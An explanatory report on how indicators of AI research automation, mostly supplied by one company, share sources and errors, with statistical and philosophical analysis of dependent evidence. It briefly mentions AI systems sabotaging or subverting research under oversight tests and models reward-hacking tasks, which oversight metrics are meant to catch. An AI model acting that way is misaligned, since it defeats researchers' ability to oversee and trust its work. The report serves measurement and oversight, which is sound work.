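# Common-source dependence among indicators of AI research automation

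## The indicators and where they come from

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of AI research and development, including writing and debugging code, setting up and monitoring experiments, and deciding which ideas to test. It ranges from an engineer having a model draft a function to full automation, in which a company's models would choose and run the experiments and train their own successors without human direction. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI research automation for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), found that the leading companies already use their own best models, often before public release, to build better ones.

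Governments have two reasons to care how far the automation of AI research has gone. As AI systems take over more of the research, people are likely to understand and check less of it. And if research speeds up, outsiders have less time to notice and respond to a dangerous new capability, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In the extreme case the gains compound, because better models do better research, which produces still better models. The workshop's participants disagreed widely about how likely that is, though most accepted that it is possible. Toner and colleagues describe a version in which research accelerates enormously and in secret inside a company, and outsiders see few effects until the resulting systems start to operate in the world.

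Some of the demand for warning comes from inside the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). Their statement, which Jack Clark of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reprinted, cites the risk that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control them. To slow research at the right moment, a government would have to know when that moment had come, and people already disagree about that. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those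 models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Nobody can observe the extent of AI research automation directly, so people rely on indicators, which are published numbers or judgements that they take as signs of it. Most of these come from a handful of companies, so one mistake at the source can affect several indicators at once. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

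### Four families of indicator

A benchmark score measures how well a model does on a fixed set of tasks. For example, Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that the resulting code ran at roughly three times the original speed in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026.

Staff estimates come from asking the people who do the work. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast because of AI tools.

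Usage and output figures count what happens during ordinary work. One of the best known comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers each contributed about eight times as many lines of code per day as they used to.

Rate-of-progress indicators compare how fast models improve now with how fast they improved before. The leading example uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

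The fourth family depends on the first because its rate is computed from benchmark scores. A fault in the scores can therefore carry over into the rate.

### Researcher speedup and acceleration

Most of the apparent conflict between the figures 52, 8, 3 and 1.9 comes from confusing two quantities. Researcher speedup is how many times faster a person works with AI than without it. Acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in an earlier reference period.

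Speedup estimates and METR's acceleration figure use different baselines. A speedup compares today's work with the same work done without AI. METR's figure compares the past year with a previous period, and Toner and colleagues found that many technical staff at AI companies already spent much of their time using AI tools during that period. The two numbers would therefore differ even if every hour saved led directly to better models.

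It doesn't, because research also needs computing power. An experiment that takes a week on the available chips takes a week however quickly somebody wrote its code. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts a number on the loss. Its best guess is that staff who worked four times as fast would make AI progress go about 1.75 times as fast. (The same essay calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were in fact delivering the fourfold speedup.)

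One way to read that guess is to suppose that the pace of progress grows as the labour speedup raised to some power *a*. Then 4^*a* = 1.75, so *a* is about 0.4. By the same rule, a threefold labour speedup would make progress about 1.6 times as fast, and staff would have to work about 5.6 times as fast to double the pace of progress through faster labour alone. This is arithmetic on one informed guess, and the true relation may have a different shape, but it illustrates how much the two speedups can differ.

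Acceleration can also come from sources other than AI labour, such as more chips or staff. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration at Anthropic, though Bot Mutiny notes that METR called this judgement substantially uncertain.

Code output is a still less direct measure of progress. In a July 2026 analysis of Anthropic, METR (2026) distinguished the growth in code from the uplift to researchers and the uplift to research and development as a whole. On one set of assumptions, in which AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, the uplift to researchers was between 2.33 and 2.66, and METR listed reasons why even that might be too high. It also noted that a researcher speedup above two is compatible with Anthropic's statement that its overall uplift was "well short of" two. Anthropic could therefore have been producing eight times as much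 code while its researchers worked somewhat more than twice as fast and its overall progress was less than twice as fast.

### Two proposals to watch many indicators at once

No single number is enough to decide whether to raise a warning, so two groups have each proposed a dashboard, a set of indicators to be read together. Toner and colleagues sort theirs into three categories. Asterisks in the table mark the indicators they rated both especially valuable and especially feasible to collect now.

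| Category | Indicators | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad AI capabilities | Tasks that take people a long time*; "messy" tasks with vague goals or much context; picking up new facts and skills on the fly | May give early notice; useful for other purposes too | Hard to define; no direct measure of AI research automation |
| Benchmarks for AI research skills | Software and hardware engineering; conducting experiments; coming up with ideas; strategy and leadership | May give early notice; repeatable numbers | Unlikely to reflect real use fully; hard to build for the higher skills |
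| Signs inside AI companies | Division of research spending; hiring patterns; size and difficulty of the tasks staff hand to AI; kinds of task left to people; gap between internal and public models; measured research progress*; researchers' impressions* | Reflect real use; bear directly on the question | May lag behind events; hard to collect consistently; may expose trade secrets |

The four research skills are ranked from engineering at the lowest level to strategy at the highest. Full automation requires strategy, but data on that skill may not appear until shortly before full automation does, which is a problem for a warning system. The workshop's partial remedy was to measure how long models take to get from one level to the next, which is some evidence of when they will reach the last. Another problem, marked by the asterisks, is that two of the three best-rated indicators are internal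 to the companies.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) is more detailed, with 14 metrics in four groups. Some of them track how well people still oversee the research, rather than how much of it AI does.

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experimental | AI scores on research tasks; trials that compare AI alone, people alone and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches an AI under instructions to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given performance |
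| Survey | Staff views on AI use and productivity; the part AI plays in high-stakes decisions |
| Operational | How researchers divide their time, as software tracks it; defects in AI-generated work; incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research |
| Organisational | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; division of computing power among activities; share of spending that goes on computing; lists of what AI systems may do without approval |

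For many of these indicators, Chan and colleagues also judged how sensitive a company would find the information. They rated sensitivity low for benchmark scores and staff surveys, moderate to high for defects, subversion incidents and headcount, and high for AI's part in high-stakes decisions. Companies thus have the least reason to withhold the kinds of figures that already circulate most. Even these figures are published selectively, since a company will probably publish strong benchmark results to attract customers and recruits but might not publish weak ones.

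Both proposals depend on the indicators making up for each other's weaknesses. Chan and colleagues call their metrics "most useful in combination". That works to the extent that the weaknesses differ, and their notes give some reason to doubt that they do. They warn that the trials with people and mixed teams, and the measure of computing efficiency, have many of the same limits as benchmark scores. So three of the 14 share a set of faults, whichever company runs the tests.

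### The provenance chain

Toner and colleagues observe that anybody who wants evidence on AI research automation is "heavily reliant on voluntary releases of information from frontier AI companies". They say these releases are patchy because companies have little incentive to spend effort on collecting the data, and what they do collect may be commercially sensitive. Companies may also gain by sharing selectively, for example to support a story that attracts investors. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's transparency law for frontier AI, both recent when the workshop report came out in January 2026, did little to make these particular indicators public. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, a November report for the Associated Press (Chan and Huamani, 2026), still described AI companies as the primary source of details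 about the technology and its risks.

Every indicator has a provenance chain of five links: the system measured, the task or question, who runs or answers it, who scores it, and who decides what is published. An error could enter at any of these links, so saying only that an indicator comes from a company is too coarse to show where.

The system measured matters because outsiders can't test a model without access to it. Mythos Preview, the model behind the 52-fold result, was unreleased at the time. Even for its ordinary evaluations, METR uses access and tokens (the units in which companies meter model use) that the companies provide.

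The choice of task or question can change a result substantially. In METR's survey, the respondents who reported a median 3x change in speed reported only a 1.4x to 2x change in the *value* of their work.

Whoever runs a benchmark chooses the software around the model, which Chan and colleagues list among the factors that affect scores. Survey results similarly depend on the respondents, whose memories and hopes influence their answers.

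An indicator's score may come from a timer, a line counter, another AI model or a person judging their own work, and each of these is prone to different errors.

The last step is deciding what to publish. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

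The table follows one indicator from each family along the chain. The example for staff estimates is Anthropic's internal survey of model use. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that this survey is among the non-public evidence behind the company's February 2026 risk report. A filled circle marks a link that the company holds, and a half-filled circle marks a link that it shares with an outsider.

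| Indicator | System measured | Task or question | Who runs or answers it | Who scores it | Who decides what is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score: training-code test, about 52 times | ● Mythos Preview, then unreleased | ● Anthropic's internal test | ● Anthropic | ● Anthropic | ● Anthropic |
| Staff estimate: internal survey of model use | ● Anthropic's models, as its staff use them | ● Anthropic's questions | ● Anthropic's staff | ● The same staff, judging their own work | ● Anthropic, which released a summary |
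| Output figure: code per engineer, about 8 times | ● Anthropic's engineers and the Claude models they use | ● Lines of code, Anthropic's choice of measure | ● The engineers, in their daily work | ● Anthropic's own count | ● Anthropic |
| Rate of progress: AECI growth, 1.9 times | ● Anthropic's models | ● AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index | ● Anthropic, which supplied the data | ◐ Anthropic's scores, METR's trend estimate | ◐ METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions |

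Anthropic alone holds 18 of the 20 links and shares the other two. Such a high share was inevitable because all four indicators are about one company, and a different selection would show less dependence on a single source. In METR's survey, for example, METR set the questions and published the answers, and some of the respondents were its own staff. The AI tools are the only link in that survey that has to come from the AI companies.

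A company can hold a link without misreporting, and Anthropic itself warned that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". But as Tom's Hardware points out, the company's figures are unaudited and appeared days after it filed to go public. An outsider who suspects an error in one of the first three rows has no link in that row to check it with.

A common source is a link that two or more indicators share, and a common-mode error is a single error that moves several indicators at once because they have a common source. Suppose Anthropic had unintentionally trained its models to be unusually good at the kind of tidy task its testers like to set. The training-code result would go up. AECI might also go up and raise the measured rate of progress, and staff who had seen the scores rise might well rate the tools more highly in the next survey. Three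 families of indicators would then agree, but all three would be too high because of the same error.

### What "independent" means

Two indicators are independent, in the sense used here, if their errors are unrelated once the true level of automation is held fixed. If AI research automation is advancing, good indicators of it will all rise together, so a shared rise doesn't show that they are dependent. Suppose someone knew exactly how far automation had gone, and then learned that the benchmark scores overstated it. If that would make them expect the staff estimates to be too high as well, the two indicators are dependent.

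Reports from different publishers can depend on the same source. Chan and Huamani at the Associated Press and the website Bot Mutiny both reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Both were relaying an analysis by METR, which relied on data and interviews that Anthropic supplied. The analysis adds evidence, because outsiders chose the method and could have reached an unwelcome conclusion. METR could correct a badly fitted trend, but a flaw in the underlying scores that neither METR nor Anthropic knew about would still affect its results.

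Errors in different indicators can also become correlated when no company connects them. In METR's survey, its own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other subgroup. METR suspects that they had in mind earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI raises their productivity. If so, published results from one kind of study influenced the answers in another. This made the answers less independent, though it may well have made them more accurate.

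Indicators from a common source can have related errors, but they do not always. A faulty timer in Anthropic's training-code test, for example, would not affect the company's count of merged code, even though Anthropic produces both numbers. How much weight a set of indicators loses depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. The provenance chain shows where to look for that correlation but not how strong it is.

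## How shared errors reduce the weight of evidence

A simple statistical model gives an idea of how much weight a set of indicators loses when their errors are correlated. Suppose that several indicators all estimate one quantity, such as the acceleration at a single company. Each reading then has three parts:

reading = truth + shared error + private error

The shared error is the same for every indicator in the set. It might arise because a company's models do unusually well on tidy tasks and all the indicators depend on such tasks in some way. Each indicator also has a private error that affects only that indicator, as when a timer runs slow. We assume for now that both kinds of error average zero, that neither depends on the truth, and that the private errors are unrelated to the shared error and to each other.

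### What averaging can't remove

People usually deal with noisy readings by averaging them. This reduces the errors private to each reading, because some are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. The shared error is in every reading, so averaging does not reduce it.

The usual measure of how widely errors spread is their variance, which for errors that average zero is the mean of their squares. Write *S* for the variance of the shared error and *P* for the variance of each private error, so that a single indicator has an error variance of *S* + *P*. The sum of *n* unrelated private errors has a variance of *nP*, and dividing a sum by *n* divides its variance by *n*². For the average of *n* indicators, then,

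error variance = *S* + *P*/*n*

As *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first doesn't change.

Let *S* and *P* both be 0.5, so that one indicator has an error variance of 1. The average of six such indicators has an error variance of 0.58, and the average of a hundred still has 0.505. If the six had no shared error, the variance of their average would be 0.17. The typical size of the error, which is the square root of the variance, is 0.76 with the shared error and 0.41 without it. An analyst who wrongly treated the six as independent would report a margin of error about half as wide as it should be.

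### The effective number of indicators

The error correlation, *r*, is the fraction of an indicator's error variance that comes from the shared error, *S*/(*S* + *P*). In the example it is 0.5. To turn it into a count, ask how many fully independent indicators, each as precise as the ones in the set, would have an equally accurate average. An average of *k* independent indicators has an error variance of (*S* + *P*)/*k*. Setting this equal to *S* + *P*/*n* and solving for *k* gives the effective number of indicators:

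effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Error correlation *r* | 2 indicators | 6 indicators | 12 indicators | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 4 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 3 | 3.75 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.85 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

With *r* at 0.5, six indicators carry as much weight as 1.7 independent ones. Doubling the set to twelve raises this only to 1.85, and adding more indicators can never raise it above 2, because the limit is 1/*r*. Even an *r* of 0.1, which most people would call weak, reduces the weight of twelve indicators by more than half.

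Effective numbers add up when errors are unrelated, so adding one equally precise indicator from an independent source to the original six raises the total from 1.7 to 2.7. A seventh indicator from the same source would raise it only to 1.75. The independent indicator would add as much as that seventh one even if its error variance were 28 times that of the others, which means a typical error more than five times as large.

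An analyst gets the full benefit only by giving the outside indicator 37 percent of the weight and dividing the rest among the other six. A plain average of all seven gives it only 14 percent, which reduces the effective number to 2.2.

The effective number can also be misleading, because its unit is one indicator from the set, and the indicators may be poor. If the private variance in the example triples from 0.5 to 1.5, the error correlation falls to 0.25 and the effective number of the six indicators rises to 2.7. The correlation falls only because each indicator has become noisier, and the error variance of their average rises from 0.58 to 0.75.

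Real dashboards are also less regular than the model, since some pairs of indicators share several links of their provenance chains and others share none. If the indicators are equally precise, the formula still holds for a plain average when *r* is the mean error correlation over all pairs, though a weighted average may then be more accurate.

A known bias belongs in *S* only to the extent that readers can't correct for it. Anthropic warned that its eightfold code figure overstates the gain in productivity, so readers can adjust the figure down, but they don't know by how much. That uncertainty counts as error here.

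### Clemen and Winkler on the limits of dependent sources

Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out the general theory in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They allowed the sources' errors to have any joint distribution, but paid special attention to the multivariate normal, the bell curve extended to several variables, because it is tractable and often a reasonable approximation. They found that a set of dependent sources carries the same information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on its precision "tend to be remarkably low". The formula above, as presented by Broomell and Budescu in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, is Clemen and Winkler's result for the case in which every pair of sources has the same correlation.

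Clemen and Winkler also compared how much dependent information and perfect information (knowing the truth) are worth to someone making a decision. When sources are dependent, the value of each additional source can fall very quickly, and even an unlimited number of sources can be worth considerably less than perfect information.

Suppose, for the same six indicators, that a regulator's initial uncertainty has the same variance as one indicator's error, that all the distributions are normal, and that the harm from a mistake grows with the square of its size. One indicator then removes 50 percent of the expected harm, all six remove 63 percent, and an unlimited number of similar ones would remove 67 percent. The six together with one outside indicator remove 73 percent. The regulator would therefore gain more from adding one outside indicator than from adding any number from the original source.

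How much of this applies to a given dashboard depends on *r*, which the model takes as an input. The value of *r* cannot be read off from how closely the indicators move together.

### Why good indicators should agree

Good indicators agree because they measure the same thing, as accurate thermometers in one room do. Agreement reduces their combined weight as evidence only when it comes from shared errors, which would make the indicators move together even if the true level of automation stayed fixed.

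It is hard to tell from the readings alone whether indicators agree because they track the true level of automation or because they share errors. Suppose that the true level changes over several years, with a variance nine times that of each indicator's error. Two indicators with unrelated errors will then have a correlation of 0.90. If their errors have a correlation, *r*, of 0.5, their readings will have a correlation of 0.95. A few years of data would rarely reveal such a small difference, yet at *r* = 0.5 six indicators provide only as much evidence as 1.7 independent ones. Estimating *r* therefore requires separate information about the true level of automation.

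The same caution applies to studies of human experts, whose forecasts may agree partly because they are right. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year, each using the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had a mean correlation of 0.60. Other studies they cite found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. If these were purely correlations between errors, a panel of any size would be worth less than two independent experts.

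Broomell and Budescu modelled why experts agree. In their model, each expert takes a weighted average of the available cues, such as test results or past sales, and adds random noise. Experts agree more when the cues are correlated, when there are more cues and when they weigh the cues alike, and less when their judgments are noisier. Correlation among the cues was a central factor. Two people who weigh the same figures in the same way will reach the same answer, apart from noise, even if the figures are wrong. So when several outside analysts read the same company announcements and agree, their agreement is mostly evidence that they interpreted the announcements in the same way.

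### When likelihood ratios multiply

Warning systems often have to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company has crossed a threshold. For such questions, the requirement that errors be unrelated becomes conditional independence. Two pieces of evidence, E₁ and E₂, are conditionally independent given a hypothesis H if

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

where P(E₁ | H) is the probability of seeing E₁ if H is true. The same has to hold if H is false. In other words, somebody who already knew whether H was true could learn nothing about one piece of evidence from the other. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, pass on an example from the philosopher Branden Fitelson: newspaper and radio reports of the same baseball game. The reports will usually name the same winner, so they are strongly correlated. Yet a listener who had been at the game would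 have no reason to expect a mistake in the newspaper just because the radio had made one.

The weight of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing it if H is true divided by the probability of seeing it if H is false. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on H after seeing the evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. For two pieces of evidence the combined ratio is always

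[P(E₁ | H) / P(E₁ | not H)] × [P(E₂ | E₁ and H) / P(E₂ | E₁ and not H)]

The second factor contains E₁ because the first reading may change how likely the second one is. If the two readings are conditionally independent, E₁ drops out and the second factor is the likelihood ratio of E₂ alone. Otherwise, multiplying the two separate ratios gives the right answer only by coincidence.

Suppose that an indicator reads "high" with probability 0.9 if a company has crossed the threshold and 0.3 if it hasn't. One high reading has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises a 50 percent probability to 75 percent. Two conditionally independent high readings have a combined ratio of 9 and raise it to 90 percent. But suppose the indicators share a source, so that after one high reading the other is also high with probability 0.95 if the company has crossed the threshold and 0.8 if it hasn't. The second reading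 then multiplies the ratio by only about 1.2, for a combined ratio of about 3.6 and a probability of 78 percent. The error from treating such indicators as independent grows quickly with their number. If six high readings all repeat a single source, the odds are still 3 to 1, but multiplying their ratios gives 729 to 1.

Even indicators with unrelated errors can be dependent when the question is whether a company has crossed an automation threshold. A company that hasn't crossed it might be just short of it or a long way off. A high reading on one indicator makes "just short" more likely, which makes a high reading on the other more likely too. The readings are independent given the exact level of automation, so an analyst can avoid the problem by estimating that level first and then asking whether it crosses the threshold.

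Schupbach's *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* argues that probabilistic independence fails to capture the kind of diversity that matters when people check a result in several ways. Stegenga and Menon find one part of this argument compelling. If a hypothesis is false, a rival hypothesis may be true and may explain all the evidence, so that seeing one piece raises the chance of seeing the next. They still defend conditional independence as a sufficient condition, and they proved that two conditionally independent pieces of evidence that each support a hypothesis always support it more strongly together than either does alone. They add that it is unclear how often researchers can know that the condition holds.

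### Different methods with a shared step

In practice, people judge independence by whether the methods look different. Stegenga and Menon describe two cases from biology in which this misled people or could have.

In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it with both light and electron microscopes, and after fixing the cells in several ways. Most scientists now believe it was an artefact. The apparently varied evidence depended on a shared technique for preparing the samples, and new ways of fixing bacteria helped change scientists' minds.

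In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues had six kinds of evidence that DNA is the substance that passes traits from one strain of bacteria to another, including the substance's chemical composition, molecular weight and reaction to enzymes. Critics replied that all six tests used the same purified extract, which could have contained up to 5 percent undetected protein. The criticism was fair, although the hypothesis was right. When tests share a step, their agreement is weaker evidence, but their conclusion may still be true.

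A shared assumption weakens the combined evidence only if there is a real chance that it is wrong. Stegenga and Menon point out that two instruments can both rely on wave optics without causing concern, because the theory is so well established. Similarly, two indicators on a dashboard can safely share a model's release date, but not unpublished scores from one company's own test.

Separate methods can also fail to give conditionally independent evidence. Stegenga and Menon imagine a murder case in which half the suspects come from La Jolla. A hair at the scene shows that the murderer is blond, and a bloodstain shows that the murderer has type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60 percent are blond and 60 percent have type A blood, against 40 percent for each trait among the others. Each clue alone therefore raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla. But only 20 percent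 of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, against 40 percent of the others, so the two clues together lower that probability from one half to one third. The clues are dependent because the traits are correlated within each group of suspects, even though the laboratory tests had nothing in common.

Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived, but a similar one could arise on a dashboard. A rise in AI-written code would suggest that AI is doing more useful research work, and so would a fall in defects reported by staff. But if both happened at once, staff might have stopped checking the code. Tracing provenance chains would not reveal this, because the two counts could come from separate systems even though the interpretation of one depends on the other.

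### Does varied evidence always confirm more?

In philosophy of science, the variety-of-evidence thesis is the claim that more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann showed in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* (2002) and their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that the thesis can fail.

One model assumes that nobody knows whether a source is reliable. A reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable source answers at random, with the same chance of saying "yes" whether the hypothesis is true or false. Suppose a source has a 20 percent chance of being reliable and an unreliable one says "yes" 20 percent of the time. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of a "yes" is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.36. If it is false, the chance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The likelihood ratio for one "yes" is therefore 2.25,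 and for a "yes" from each of two independent sources it is 2.25², or about 5.1.

An unreliable source would answer "yes" twice only 4 percent of the time. When one source does answer "yes" twice, the likelihood ratio is (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.04)/(0.8 × 0.04), or 7.25. This is higher than the ratio for two independent sources that each answer "yes" once, because the repetition is evidence that the source isn't answering at random. If the hypothesis starts at even odds, the probability that the source is reliable rises from 20 percent to 38 percent after the first "yes" and 76 percent after the second.

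Bovens and Hartmann's exception arises only when the probability that a source is unreliable *and* would say "no" is greater than one half. An unreliable source that says "yes" at least half the time can never meet this condition. That rules out most cases in which a company reports what suits it, since the company would probably give those answers even if its evidence were worthless. The exception would be more relevant to a company that kept publishing figures against its own interest.

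Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to the assumption that unreliable sources answer at random. Scientists who distrust a source usually suspect a bias that will recur every time they repeat the measurement. For example, running the same calculation again on the same bad data will give the same bad answer.

Claveau's main example is the OPERA experiment, which in 2011 seemed to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. Claveau suggests that if the team had repeated the measurement with an identical setup and got the same result, other physicists would have been unimpressed. A second group, ICARUS, used its own detector but the same neutrino beam from CERN, so it could expose a fault in OPERA's detector but not one in the beam. The fault turned out to be in OPERA's detector.

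Claveau therefore replaced the random source with one that, if unreliable, always says "yes" or always says "no". With the same figures as before, the second "yes" from one source now adds nothing at all:

| Two "yes" reports from | How an unreliable source behaves | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of the hypothesis, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| two independent sources | at random or with a fixed bias | 5.1 | 84% |
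| one source | answers at random each time | 7.25 | 88% |
| one source | has a fixed bias | 2.25 | 69% |

On Claveau's assumption, two independent sources always confirm more than one source used twice, as long as there is some chance that they are reliable. The same is true in the shared-error model when *r* is 1, since any number of indicators is then worth one. For indicators of AI research automation, a fixed bias is usually the more realistic assumption, because a leaked test question or a leading survey question biases each reading in the same direction.

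The result also depends on how sources are assumed to err. In Bovens and Hartmann's model and in Claveau's, reliable sources never err. Osimani and Landes, in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, let reliable sources make random errors and biased ones favour one answer without always giving it. The thesis still fails in their model, but over a considerably smaller range of cases. Their model also shows how a long run of agreement can suggest bias, since reliable but noisy indicators should occasionally disagree. Suppose that the hypothesis is true, and that a reliable source says "yes" 80 percent of the time and a biased one 95 percent. The biased source is then between five and six times as likely as the reliable one to give ten "yes" reports in a row.

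Claveau found that the thesis also failed for partly independent sources, but only if each source was at least 82 percent likely to be unreliable. When sources are that likely to be unreliable, a second "yes" can suggest that both have the same bias, and it can make the hypothesis less probable than it was after the first. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, traced these failures to an inconsistent way of measuring partial independence and showed that they disappeared with a simpler measure.

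Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found a more awkward result for the thesis. They kept the fixed biases but distinguished between using different sources and testing different consequences of the hypothesis. In their model, with everything else equal, two fully independent sources always confirm the hypothesis more than one shared source does, but testing a different consequence does not always confirm it more than testing the same one again.

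In one of their examples, a source is 75 percent likely to be reliable, and the hypothesis starts at 50 percent. Each consequence has a 33 percent chance of occurring if the hypothesis is true and a 1 percent chance if it is false. One positive report raises the hypothesis to 79 percent. A second positive report from the same source on the same consequence leaves it there, but one on a different consequence lowers it to 67 percent. Two uncommon consequences are unlikely to have both occurred, so the more likely explanation is that the source is biased towards positive reports. The probability of this bias rises from 8 percent to 39 percent after the first report, and to 67 percent after the report on a different consequence. The hypothesis can lose support in this way only if a consequence is less likely to occur when the hypothesis is true (here 33 percent) than to be absent when it is false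 (here 99 percent). Claveau and Grenier also considered partly independent sources, using the measure that Landes criticised, and found that more independence between sources can weaken confirmation, even if the sources are probably reliable. They conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

The four families of indicator on a dashboard differ mainly in what they measure. Benchmark scores, staff estimates, code counts and rates of progress concern different consequences of automation, but one company can supply all of them. In Claveau and Grenier's model, a second report from the same source can add less if it concerns a different consequence than if it repeats the first, while replacing a shared source with a fully independent one always helps. Schupbach's alternative to probabilistic independence, which builds on work by the philosopher Paul Horwich, leads to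 a similar preference for independent sources. On that approach, new evidence is valuable if it can eliminate a rival explanation of the existing evidence. When six figures from one company agree, the obvious rival explanation is a fault in something they share, and a seventh figure that depends on the same thing can't rule out that fault.

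## Benchmark scores and the rates of progress computed from them

Benchmark scores are the easiest indicators to collect in large numbers. Any error shared by many scores carries over into the rates of progress computed from them. The sources of these errors depend on how people produce the scores.

### How testers produce a score

A score depends on the test set-up as well as on the model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tests models on its own tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Staff first choose a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and returns the results of its actions. They try the model on a small set of practice tasks and adjust the scaffold if it causes spurious failures. Then they run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about a thousand runs, within limits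 on time and tokens. A program scores each run. METR then uses keyword searches, AI models and staff review to look for reward hacks, in which a model passes a task without doing it as intended. Human reviewers decide whether to change the score.

Most of these choices can change the result. A model that runs out of tokens may fail a task it would have finished with a larger budget, and a reviewer who misses a reward hack records a success that the model didn't earn. A model can also have several scores, because it may do better when it reasons for longer before answering. In one analysis, Epoch AI kept only each model's best score.

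Test set-ups also differ between testers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its data combined Epoch AI's own tests, which used a consistent set-up, with outside results, which generally did not. Some of the index's scores come from developers' own reports. Because developers may publish only their best results, Epoch AI also runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards, which report results whether or not they are flattering.

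A badly chosen scaffold on one benchmark affects only the model's score on that benchmark. But if a developer tunes its scaffolds more carefully for its own model than for its competitors' models, all the scores it publishes will favour its own model.

### Faults that move many benchmarks at once

A benchmark's questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, a problem that researchers call contamination. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. The same training data can contain material from many benchmarks, so contamination can raise many scores together.

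METR (2026) looked for signs of this in March, when about 15 percent of its tasks were public, by comparing models' time horizons with and without those tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. Removing the public tasks changed most models' time horizons by 5 to 10 percent, raising some and lowering others. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, it cut the time horizon from about 12 hours to about 7. Almost all of that drop came from a few machine-learning research problems in the RE-Bench set.

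Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. Opus 4.6 also did well on similar problems elsewhere, so METR suspected that the drop mainly reflected how much a few tasks can affect the result. That seems the likelier explanation, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm it, because a model that had seen the answers would also do well on those tasks.

A company can also raise scores without using any test material, by training its models on the kinds of problem that tests contain. *How to game the METR plot* points out that descriptions of most of the tasks in METR's set are public. Only six of the tasks given to Claude 3.7 Sonnet were in the two-to-four-hour range, and most of those six came from cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore expect a longer time horizon for a model trained on such contests.

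Training can favour tested skills even if nobody intends to influence the tests. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where software can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Testers like such problems for the same reason. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three metrics, all concentrated in those two fields. It found no such change on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models must solve without external tools. Recent training hadn't focused on that set-up. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so it could easily have missed a change.

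The gains in programming are real, and much of AI research is programming. But it is a mistake to take them as a sign of equal gains in skills that software can't check, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. This mistake is easy to make with any automatically scored benchmark.

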